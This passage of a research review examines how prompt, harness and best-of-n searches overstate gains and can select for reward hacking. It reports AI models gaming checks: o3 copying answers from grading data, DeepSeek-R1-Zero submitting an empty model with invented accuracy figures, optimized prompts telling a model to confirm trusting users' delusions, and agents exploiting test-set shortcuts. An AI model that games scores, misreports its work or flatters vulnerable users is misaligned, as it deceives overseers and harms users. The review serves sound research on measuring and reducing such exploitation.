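3. If the wealth reaches 20, PACE accepts the new prompt. If the problems run out first, it rejects it.

If the new prompt is no better, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, even though PACE checks after every problem. This guarantee applies to each candidate separately, not to the whole search, and assumes that the search tests a single prompt chosen in advance, not the best of several.

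Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, reusing 40 problems to select changes and using 120 separate problems to check each accepted change. In one experiment, the starting prompt deliberately included a harmful instruction, and removing it produced a large, real gain. PACE accepted only that change. Greedy acceptance accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them did not help on the separate problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules ended with the same gain. With the largest model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that this difference could be due to chance.

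In the other experiment, no large gain was available and the models' outputs were partly random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72 to 100% did not help, while PACE made fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance. None of the largest model's accepted changes helped, but it lost nothing, which is possible because Shawn's count of false changes includes harmless ones. Each result comes from three runs.

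Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones. Randomness in the answers is one plausible reason for the difference. Their program scored each instruction once per item and stored the result, so a lucky score kept making the current instruction harder to replace. Rescoring the current instruction every round on newly sampled answers largely removes that advantage.

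A strict acceptance rule like PACE is most useful when real improvements are large and unnecessary changes are harmful. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses to accept a change, which is easy when the change fixes most failures but nearly impossible with 16 items. When Shawn planted a milder handicap worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them, while greedy acceptance recovered all 18.

### Checking the final gain on new items

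A developer can also leave the search as it is and correct only the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the search had not used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a search with 16 selection items normally uses.

Across 151 such searches, gains measured on the selection set were on average 10.8 points too high, and the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single estimate was 15.5 points. Measuring on the 64 new items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. Since the average real gain was only 6.2 points, a developer still could not tell from one check whether a search had helped. With 128 new items the typical error was 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

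Shrinking each accepted gain, using only the scores the search had already collected, also removed most of the average bias. But the resulting estimates still had a typical error of 10.7 points, and within individual settings they were off by as much as 8.5 points on average. Shrinkage corrects for luck that differs between the candidates in a generation, but not for luck they share.

### Averaging over many splits with SIREN

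A single held-out check uses each new item only for the final measurement. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method that uses the same items both to choose among candidates and to evaluate the choice, but never at the same time.

1. When the search ends, the developer freezes the shortlist of candidates it has kept.
2. The developer scores every candidate on a separate pool of tasks that the search did not use.
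3. SIREN splits this pool at random into a scoring half and an evaluation half.
4. It turns each candidate's average score Sₖ on the scoring half into a weight qₖ = exp(Sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/τ). A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the best candidate, and a large τ spreads it evenly.
5. It uses these weights to average the candidates' scores on the evaluation half.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for ten random splits and averages the results.
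7. A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval. SIREN calculates how much each task contributed to the result, both directly and through its effect on the weights. It multiplies the deviations of these contributions from their average by random numbers and adds them up. The spread of the total over 2,000 repetitions shows how much the result would vary with a different pool of tasks.

The last step does not require rerunning the search. It also uses the same random number for a task across all models and search budgets, so comparisons between them account for the randomness they share.

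Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They tuned prompts for 11 open models with random search and with DSPy, at four budgets, which gave 176 cases. The top candidate's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. In 67 cases, relying on that score gave the wrong answer about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points, and it gave the wrong answer in nine cases.

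Most of this difference comes from the choice of reference value. The researchers set τ to 1, and scores lie between 0 and 1, so a prompt that is 10 points more accurate than another gets only about 11% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average quality, and a developer who deploys the best candidate should expect to do better. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the top candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about tuning in 165 of the 176 cases.

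The optimizer's curse was thus small in this experiment, as theory predicts for at most ten candidates and more than 1,000 evaluation questions. SIREN's main benefit is a more reliable confidence interval. In simulations with two nearly equal candidates, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when each split picked only the winner, compared with 93.7 to 96.0% with SIREN's gradual weights. The theoretical guarantee applies only to the frozen shortlist, so the interval does not measure how much the result would vary if the developer reran the whole search.

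### How much scores move when nothing changes

Evaluating an unchanged system repeatedly shows how large a gain can appear by chance. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for self-training, in which a model learns from a selection of its own answers. Self-training changes the weights, so it belongs to the first step of stacked optimization. But the same control would work for a prompt search if the developer included an exact copy of the current prompt among the candidates and scored it again.

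The researchers evaluated an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B twice on 200 math problems, taking one answer per problem with random sampling turned off. Six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, even though the model had not changed. Much of this noise came from batching, in which a server processes many requests together. With up to 64 requests running at once, 16 verdicts changed between two evaluations, compared with four when the requests ran one at a time. Hu and Tang found similar noise on GSM8K, where rerunning an unchanged instruction changed the verdicts on up to 9.8% of problems.

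A common test for new abilities also gave false results. It counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterward. In one comparison of the untrained model with itself, the test counted 7 of 25 competition problems as newly learned. Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven, which made the stricter rule look reliable. But when Xu and colleagues made 110 such comparisons, the false rate under that rule was still 5.8%.

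The controlled results also show that a higher average can hide losses. One self-training method raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a set of 1,163 problems, but the model failed 106 problems it had solved before. In comparable evaluations, the untrained model typically lost eight problems by chance. A prompt search judged by its average score could hide similar losses.

For agents that act over many steps, scores can vary even more. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse websites and write notes to themselves after each task, while their weights stay fixed. The notes change the deployment settings, but the agent adds them as it works instead of choosing among scored alternatives. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the best and worst of three identical runs differed by 4.4 points without notes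 and by 7.8 points with one of the note-taking methods. Across two methods and 12 groups of tasks, notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, though three runs per case give only a rough estimate.

The effect of the notes also depended on the order of the tasks. In the benchmark's usual order, which starts with mostly easy tasks, notes raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. In two random orders, they lowered it by 4.5 points on average. Some notes recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use, because it could only operate a browser. Giving the note-writing model the scoring criteria, error messages and clearer limits recovered 31% of the loss. A developer who tested such a memory system once, in the usual order, could have adopted a setting that makes the agent worse on an ordinary stream of requests.

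### What tasks with correct answers leave out

TREC, Banking77, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro all have known correct answers, so a prompt can seldom raise its score without making the model more accurate. Experiments on these benchmarks can reveal overstated gains and bad choices, but they give a search little opportunity to exploit a specification flaw. These prompt-search studies also did not compare models before and after training on the score that the search used, so they cannot show whether earlier training makes a search more dangerous.

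The TREC scorer requires the exact label, so an instruction can raise the score partly by getting the model to answer in the right format. Hu and Tang wrote an instruction defining all 50 labels, and it improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model by less than one point. The model's own searches gained up to 24 points, and their best instructions gave examples, described broad categories and specified the output format. Part of that gain may come from better formatting rather than a better understanding of the questions.

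Results from the web agents hint at how a flaw could spread through deployment settings. Ye and colleagues found cases in which a faulty checker marked a correct answer as wrong, and the agent then wrote misleading notes about its supposed mistake. In some map tasks, the website failed to load and the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method in its notes and used it more often in later tasks. This resembles exploitation, because the check rewarded a guess that ignored the roads. But the researchers did not measure whether the habit raised the agent's overall score, and no search had selected the notes for raising it.

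## Experiments with deliberately flawed scores

Researchers study exploitation by building tasks around a known flaw and counting how often an agent uses it. Their experiments show that a prompt search can find such a flaw, and that some fixed models exploit flaws much more in one setting than in another.

### Prompt search on three exploitable rewards

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with reward functions they had made exploitable. For comparison, they also trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning.

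- Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, half of which include a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The reward function favors following the hint when there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles are tracking them. Notes from past conversations show whether each user follows AI advice uncritically or checks it. The reward function favors agreeing with the trusting users.
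- In Word Chain, the model builds chains such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, in which neighboring words belong to a common phrase, and then criticizes its own links. A language model reads this criticism before grading the chain, so the model can earn more by insisting that every link is sound.

GEPA found the flaw in all three tasks, and most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the flaw explicitly. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to check the user's history first. If the user had consulted doctors or lawyers, the model should debunk the suspicion and cite stress or fatigue. If the user had taken advice "as-is", it should confirm the suspicion and cite surveillance or quantum technology.

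Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning, even when they used it about as often. In Targeted Sycophancy, they very rarely mentioned that they were treating trusting users differently. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose tasks in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it first, so the difference may be smaller in tasks that require planning.

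In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. GEPA did better when its optimizer model could read example answers from a model trained on the task with reinforcement learning. Prompt search can therefore pick up strategies from a trained model's outputs, and in a stack it might write the agent's learned tricks into the agent's instructions. The experiment doesn't show whether this would make the trained agent exploit the reward more, because the prompts were for a model without that training.

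A clean prompt is also weaker evidence when the agent has already learned to exploit the score. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often skipped the self-criticism even before optimization, so the optimized prompt didn't need to mention the trick. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking more forcefully for objections. Similarly, if a support agent has learned in training to promise refunds under every prompt, an optimized prompt might not mention refunds.

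### Removing the exploit from the prompt

Instructions are easier to edit than weights. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the parts of each optimized prompt that described the exploit, a step they call sanitization. This generally lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward, and made exploitation less frequent. The remaining instructions included legitimate advice, such as how to find the best answer or structure a response.

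Sanitization sometimes left text that still caused exploitation, though less than before. In Hinted MMLU, some hints took the form of a fake grading script. A prompt that merely described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, leftover advice to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Worked examples of the exploit could also cause exploitation without any explanation, which is a particular concern with MIPROv2's demonstrations.

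Biddulph and Carroll think a person could catch most such remnants, since each search produces only one prompt to inspect. They also developed a way to remove instructions that don't contribute to the reward, which makes the remaining ones easier to check.

A prompt search can also alter the task itself. Distyl AI's *PrefPO* gives an example from TextGrad, an older prompt optimizer. The task asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt raised the number to 65. The higher number makes it easier to pass a check for 50, but the user gets a longer text than requested. Distyl AI's own optimizer reached the same 100% pass rate without changing the number.

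### How much exploitation varies with prompts and harnesses

A search over settings can increase exploitation only if some settings lead to more of it than others. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured this for a few prompts and harnesses. They asked agents to write programs that predict a target value from a table of 50 features. The agents could check their scores on a public test set as often as they liked, while the researchers kept a second test set hidden. Each of the three tasks contained a shortcut that worked only on the public set.

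In the first task, many rows came from the same source, such as one user or device. The target for a row from source e was

y = β·x + b_e + noise,

where x holds the features and b_e is an offset specific to the source. An honest program can learn β·x but can't predict b_e from the features. Since the same sources appeared in the training and public test data, a program could instead average the known targets for each source, which captures the offset too. The hidden set had only new sources, so the trick failed there. In the second task, public test rows had near-copies in the training data with the same target. In the third, the targets were coin flips, so no honest program could do better than chance.

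Each of seven agents did 180 runs. Two language-model judges classified the submitted solution as exploitative in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate was 82.5% in the task with shared sources, 72.5% in the task with near-copies and 16.3% in the coin-flip task. In the first two tasks, the typical exploitative solution had a prediction error about 1.0 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, while the difference for other solutions was 0.01. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts.

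In half the runs, the prompt included a validity rule that warned against shortcuts such as leaked or duplicated data. Prasad and colleagues also moved two models from their own harnesses to a shared one called OpenCode.

| Change | Model | Exploitation before | Exploitation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity rule added | All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| Validity rule added | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
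| Validity rule added | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Validity rule added | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| OpenCode harness | GPT-5.4 | 50.9% | 58.0% |
| OpenCode harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 67.0% |

The validity rule had an average effect of 6.2 points, but its effect varied widely between models. The rule cut GPT-5.4's exploitation by 24 points, had no significant effect on four models, and made DeepSeek V4 Pro exploit more. Neither harness change had a statistically significant effect. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help either. Ignorance of the problem is unlikely to be the main reason the rule failed, because six of the seven agents showed awareness of it in at least 88% of the runs in which both judges found exploitation.

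Prasad and colleagues compared prompts but did not search over them. Because the shortcuts raise the public score, a search that ranked prompts by that score would probably select the prompt without the validity rule for GPT-5.4, which exploits the flaw more under that prompt. For a model that exploits the flaw equally under both prompts, the shortcuts would give neither prompt an advantage. A prompt search may therefore increase exploitation in some models but not others, even when the task and the flaw are the same.

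### Changing the environment

Changes to the environment can have a larger effect than a warning in the prompt. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 realistic jobs such as building data pipelines and analyzing server logs. A program checked each agent's commands and files for shortcuts. In one log task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte file for certain record numbers, which takes about eight steps without shortcuts. Instead, it found a folder of grading data and copied the answers in two steps.

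Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the grading code, verifying intermediate steps and randomizing intermediate outputs. Exploitation fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter evaluation boundaries, including the protected grading code, reduced exploitation more than any other single measure, by 41.5%.

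Exploitation differed greatly between the two environments, but a search that ranked them by success rate would have had little basis for choosing between them. Thaman computed success with hidden checks that many shortcuts could not pass. A weaker check would have made the original environment look better. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed the checker, and only the hidden recomputation exposed it.

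The benchmark also comes close to varying training and settings independently. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. Thaman tested both models on standard tasks and on harder versions with larger files and tighter limits but the same shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Increase |
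|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 points |

R1-Zero's exploitation rose more in percentage points, while V3's rose more in relative terms. If exploitation were skill multiplied by opportunity, as in the earlier toy model, V3's sixfold increase would imply a rate of about 90% for R1-Zero on the harder tasks, but the actual rate was far lower. Still, the difference in percentage points determines how much a search can raise exploitation by choosing one setting over another, so it could raise R1-Zero's more.

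This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes a later search more dangerous. The two models differ in their whole post-training, and V3's rate on standard tasks has a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 2.6%. A search would also be unlikely to choose harder tasks, because they would probably lower the score. The results show more clearly that low exploitation in one environment doesn't guarantee it in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 0% on standard tasks but 1.8% and 1.2% on the harder ones. Exploitation also rose sharply in chains of five linked tasks, where agents first faced a step whose result they could not check themselves.

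### An exploit missing from the search

A search can't reject candidates for a weakness that its tests don't reveal. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) demonstrates this with a search over reward functions. Unlike an outer search, this one trained a new agent for every candidate reward.

The agents moved through small grid worlds where they had to find keys and open doors. They earned a reward for finishing and extra reward for satisfying four artificial needs: seeing new views, picking up objects, dropping them, and operating doors or boxes. The search tuned the importance of each need, how much an event satisfied it, and how fast it returned. Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on promising regions, using 1,560 training runs in total.

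The reward chosen by CMA-ES helped agents learn a task that was not used in the search. Their success rate averaged 0.457 over training, compared with 0.004 for agents that received only the task reward. A hand-designed reward that singled out the right key and door reached 0.768.

The agent received reward for satisfying needs, and Metoyer then added an action that emptied all of them at once. On one of the tasks used in the search, average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents trained on the task reward alone. The search had never included this action, so it had not selected for rewards that still worked when the action was available.

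Agents with the reset action collected only slightly more of the extra reward, 0.637 per episode compared with 0.592 without it. Near the end of training, they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing among the seven actions at random would. Fixation on the button is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Under the selected reward, only the need for new views returned after the agent satisfied it. Once an agent pressed reset, picking up a key or opening a door earned no extra reward for the rest of the episode, so the agent lost most of the guidance that had helped it learn. Metoyer didn't test this explanation. An outer search carries a similar risk if it evaluates prompts without a tool that the deployed agent will have.

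The study also found overstated scores. On new random seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower, with the leader falling from 0.707 to 0.587, while all three random search finalists scored higher and overtook them. Selecting finalists with lucky scores can explain the declines but not the increases, which may come from differences between the sets of seeds.

### Choosing among a fixed model's outputs

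Like an outer search, best-of-n sampling optimizes without changing the weights, but it chooses among individual outputs rather than deployment settings. Generating thousands of outputs takes little compute, so researchers have measured the effects of strong selection more precisely with best-of-n sampling than with prompt search.

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, so they could compute both the proxy score and the "true" score of every output. The true score rose and then fell, as described earlier. Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores.

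A larger language model benefited less from selection but didn't exploit the proxy noticeably more. Its true score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same. At equal proxy scores, best-of-n and reinforcement learning behaved similarly, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true score. Gao and colleagues applied each method separately to models that had learned only from example answers, so their results don't show what happens when one method follows the other.

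Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found the same rise and fall with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and much smaller proxies, some of which they trained on preferences with 25% label noise. They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. If the theorem holds, a developer could stop increasing n once the average true reward starts to fall, without missing a later rise.

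The theorem is too general as stated. Let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs at proxy rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. Averaging r over the best-of-n density given earlier, n·uⁿ⁻¹, integrating by parts and differentiating with respect to n gives the rate at which the true reward changes:

∫₀¹ r′(u) · uⁿ · |ln u| du.

As n grows, the factor uⁿ shifts the weight toward the highest ranks. If r rises and then falls, the integral can change sign only once, so the theorem holds. If r rises, falls and rises again, the integral can change sign twice. r has this shape in the earlier example of a rare loophole, where the true gain fell and later recovered.

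Khalaf and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n sampled outputs at random, with each output's probability proportional to exp(λ·score). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a large one almost always picks the top score. In a synthetic test, they reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of outputs. With a well-chosen λ, the true reward was about 10% higher than with ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Choosing λ this way requires some true reward scores, which a developer may not have.

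Exploiting a flawed scorer can also reduce accuracy on tasks with correct answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on the math problems in GSM8K rose and then fell as n increased. With a more pessimistic scoring method, accuracy kept rising.

A safety filter may not solve the problem, because the search can select for the filter's mistakes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyze a system that rejects outputs a safety model classifies as unsafe, then returns the remaining output with the highest reward score. Suppose 1% of all outputs are unsafe but pass the filter, and they score higher than any safe output. The system returns an unsafe output whenever it samples at least one of them. With n samples, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 samples and over 99% for 500.

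The effect of drawing more samples depends on the rewards given to unsafe outputs that pass the filter. If those rewards tend to be low, more samples make an unsafe choice less likely. In Wachi and colleagues' language-model experiments, however, these outputs became more likely to outrank every safe one as the number of samples grew. A prompt search has the same structure if it removes candidates that fail a safety check and then picks the highest-scoring one left. Zhu and colleagues' search for mental-health chatbot prompts worked this way, but it tested at most three new prompts per round, which left little opportunity to select for rare mistakes.

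### Optimizing a model that training has already changed

Developers can easily add best-of-n to a model already tuned on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that this can worsen exploitation of a flawed reward model, and that more samples may increase the risk. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Khalaf and colleagues don't test this warning, because both started from models without such tuning.

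*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a decline in best-of-n quality at large n after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The decline probably occurs because training makes a model's outputs more alike, which leaves the later selection less to choose from. This fits the idea that training can remove the variation a search needs. But the lost variation was in real quality, so the result doesn't show whether training also reduces variation in how much outputs exploit a flawed score.

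There is also evidence that an earlier step can make a later one much more dangerous. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a testbed with known proxy and true rewards; the researchers used the true reward only for evaluation. Several models didn't learn to exploit the proxy during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on about 15,600 example answers, fewer than 200 of which (1.2%) contained the exploit. The models still almost never exploited the proxy, but they learned to do so within 100 steps of further reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ended with exploitation rates above 96%.

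A near-zero exploitation rate after one stage of training therefore does not guarantee that further optimization will be safe. Unlike in stacked optimization, however, both steps changed the weights, which is more powerful than changing a prompt, and the first step imitated examples instead of maximizing the flawed score.

More training on a flawed score doesn't always increase exploitation. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a test in which doubling reinforcement learning from 400 to 800 steps on an easy set of coding tasks did not significantly change the exploitation rate or performance. Training length is therefore a poor measure of how much more exploitation a later search could add.

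No published experiment appears to vary training and search separately on the same flawed score. Biddulph and Carroll's tasks would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train copies of a model on the Targeted Sycophancy reward for different lengths of time, including one copy with no such training, and then run GEPA on each copy with several search budgets. Counting how often each copy supports users' delusions before and after the search would show whether the search adds more exploitation to the trained copies. Researchers could also run parallel searches that reward only accurate answers. Any new prompt may disrupt a learned trick, so these searches would show how much of the change comes from simply rewriting the prompt.

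## Large searches over harnesses and environments, tested on unseen tasks

A search over harness code or environments can change far more than a prompt search can. This gives it more ways to improve an agent, but also more ways to overfit the agent to the tasks used for selection. Five studies from 2026 ran such searches and then tested the results on tasks not used in the search. Some gains disappeared on the new tasks, while others mostly survived. Much of this variation is explained by how much the starting setup lacked and how easily details of the search tasks could end up in the winning version.

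### Security gains that disappeared

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) searched for harnesses that help an agent write secure code. They used SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which the agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The agent's code counts as functional if it passes the project's tests, and as secure if it withstands a known attack. Each search used 30 tasks. They then scored the chosen harness on 30 new tasks with the same types of crash, and on 30 more with crash types absent from the search. They report averages of three runs.

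They compared their own method, also called Harmony Harness, with two existing ones. Meta-Harness, described earlier, rewrites the harness as a whole. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) builds an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. In this comparison, it combined functionality and security into one score. The table shows the percentage-point change from the starting harness in the share of tasks with secure code.

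| Search | Search tasks | New tasks, same crash types | New tasks, new crash types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, functionality only | +3.3 | −6.7 | −3.4 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Meta-Harness, both goals | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| DGM, both goals | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness, both goals | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

DGM gained 20.0 points on its search tasks but kept none of that gain on tasks with new crash types, while Harmony Harness kept 55% of its gain. DGM's gain had already vanished on new tasks with familiar crash types, so the change of crash type was not the main reason for the loss. Yu and colleagues found that some DGM harnesses had specific bugs from the search tasks written into them. One was built on the assumption that every task involved reading past the end of a buffer in code that decodes UTF-8 text. This was true of enough search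 tasks for the harness to survive selection, but the assumption didn't help with other bugs.

With 30 tasks, each task is worth 3.3 points. If a new harness changes the outcome on one task in five, the measured gain has a standard error of about 8 points from the choice of tasks alone. DGM's true gain could therefore be somewhat above or below zero, but chance can't easily explain Harmony Harness's gains on both sets of new tasks. The figures are little help in estimating how much results would vary if the search were repeated. The tables give no error bars, and every SecRepoBench rate equals a whole number of tasks out of 30, which would be rare if the rates were averages of three differing runs. The 55% is even less certain because it is one noisy gain divided by another that selection has probably inflated.

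The researchers ran the same comparison on BaxBench, where the agent writes complete web backends. On the most unfamiliar tasks, Harmony Harness kept 10.7 points of its 21.4-point gain, and DGM kept 3.6 of 10.7. Searching for functionality alone made code less secure on three of the four sets of new tasks across the two benchmarks. Such a loss is plausible because a harness can save effort on a quality that isn't scored, but each loss amounts to only one or two tasks. On SecRepoBench, that search improved functionality by 6.6 points on the search tasks but by zero on both new sets.

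### Why Harmony Harness kept more

Harmony Harness keeps several harnesses, each for a different balance between functionality and security. To judge a harness, it measures how far the harness falls short of the best score so far on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by the weight that the balance gives that goal, and uses the larger result. Suppose the best scores are 80% for functionality and 90% for security, and the weights are equal. A harness that scores 75% on functionality and 70% on security has shortfalls of 5 and 20 points, so Harmony Harness judges it by security alone. A version with better functionality but worse security could not replace it.

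The method also separates general changes from those specific to one benchmark. Before each edit, a language model decides whether the agent could discover the relevant fact while working. If so, the edit goes into a general folder and must make the agent look up the fact. If not, it goes into a folder that loads only for that benchmark. Another operation searches for misplaced details, such as a hard-coded file path, and moves or rewrites them. For each task, a planning model chooses which pieces of the harness to use.

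To see what each part contributed, Yu and colleagues measured how often code was both functional and secure on the 60 new SecRepoBench tasks. The starting harness scored 43.3%, while a search that rewrote the whole harness at once scored 35.0%. A search that edited tools, skills and control logic separately scored 58.3%, and adding the planning model raised this to 76.7%. Some of this improvement may come from extra computation, since on BaxBench the final harness used about 63,000 tokens per task, twice as many as the starting one.

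The researchers credit the operation that removes hard-coded details with preventing tailored harnesses in their own runs. They tested it directly on only six search tasks, and it led to one more solved task in each of two comparisons. That is too little evidence to show whether the operation helps on new tasks.

Results on other benchmarks are stronger evidence that the separation works, because only the general folder loads there. A Harmony Harness search on BaxBench raised the share of functional and secure code on SecRepoBench from 46.7% to 70.0%, while a Meta-Harness search lowered it to 36.7%. On the 357 short coding tasks in CWEval, the harness from the Harmony Harness search scored 87.4%, compared with 73.1% for a single attempt in the standard Claude Code harness. Security rose by 15.5 points and functionality fell by 2.0.

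The rule for accepting changes matters too. In one variant, the model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any version that did not lower functionality. This search scored 100% on both functionality and security across its 30 tasks, but the researchers inspected the code and found that it was not secure.

### Spending the same budget on more attempts

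A harness search runs the agent on the same tasks many times, so part of its reported gain may come from the extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness search with simpler ways of using five attempts per task. The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models and two runs.

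| Method | Solved without tests | Solved with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions of the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness search across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness search for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the first column, the agent had to choose or revise its answers using its own judgment. In the second, it could use the benchmark's tests, and in the last four rows a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Five independent attempts beat the shared harness search in both columns, which is a good reason to distrust gains that researchers report only on the tasks they used for the search.

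The comparison is less useful for deciding what to deploy. A user without the tests can't tell which of the five attempts passed, and making five attempts costs five times as much on every future task. A company pays for a harness search once, so with enough future tasks, even a small lasting improvement would cover the cost.

To test for lasting improvement, Wang and colleagues searched on 45 of the tasks, chose a harness using 10 others, and scored it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the search. When they doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6, its success rate went from 63.3% to 63.0%.

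They conclude that the search overfits its tasks, but it may instead have found little improvement to begin with. Even when they searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, with the tests available, the single-attempt success rate rose by only 2.1 points. A test on 34 tasks could also miss a real gain of a few points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a better harness can help only a little on Terminal-Bench. A shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that the models can solve, and the remaining failures may reflect the models' own limits. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent must discover, support this explanation. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness during play raised its average score on 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5. But the agent revised its harness separately for each game, so the experiment doesn't show whether a harness from one game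 would help in another.

### Starting without basic tools

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) found much larger gains on unseen tasks. Nine language models each tried to improve the harness of an agent that always ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could test their changes on 160 visible tasks, within limits of 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. The researchers then froze each model's final harness and scored it on 448 other tasks. The best harness, by GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.3, compared with 29.7 for the starting harness and 47.5 for a combination of human-built ones.

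The starting harness had a shell but no dedicated web search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for finding and reading web pages, and the score on search tasks rose from 11.7 to 44.5. Scores on office tasks changed much less, ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.3 across the nine models. The overall score weights five benchmarks equally, and two of them consist of search tasks, so those tasks account for 13.1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6-point gain.

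This largely reconciles the result with the one from Terminal-Bench. A harness search can add a missing tool that every task of the same kind needs, and the benefit carries over to new tasks. Once the harness has the basic tools, further changes tend to be smaller and more specific to the tasks used in the search.

Evo-Bench's choice of tasks also favors transfer. Huang and colleagues ran 12 harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks and dropped those on which better harnesses didn't score higher. At each level of difficulty, they kept the tasks whose scores best tracked a harness's overall quality, then randomly divided these into visible and held-out sets. Gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks. The 12 harnesses came from earlier searches by four models, three of which later took the top three places in the benchmark. Those three are strong models and might have ranked highly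 anyway, but the selection may have favored tasks that suit their style of harness.

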